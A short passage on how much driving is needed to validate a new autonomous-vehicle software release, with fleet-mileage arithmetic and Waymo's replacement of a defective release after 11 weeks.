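Miles driven with the old version are harder to use as evidence for the new one. Developers can argue that the new version is probably no worse, but as the earlier calculation showed, they need many more miles if there is even modest doubt about this. They can limit the risk by first running the new software in the background without control of the car, then releasing it to a few cars. In a fleet like Waymo's, 5% of the cars drive about 100,000 miles a week. They would need 30 weeks for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that appears once in a million miles, but Waymo replaced its defective release after only 11 weeks.
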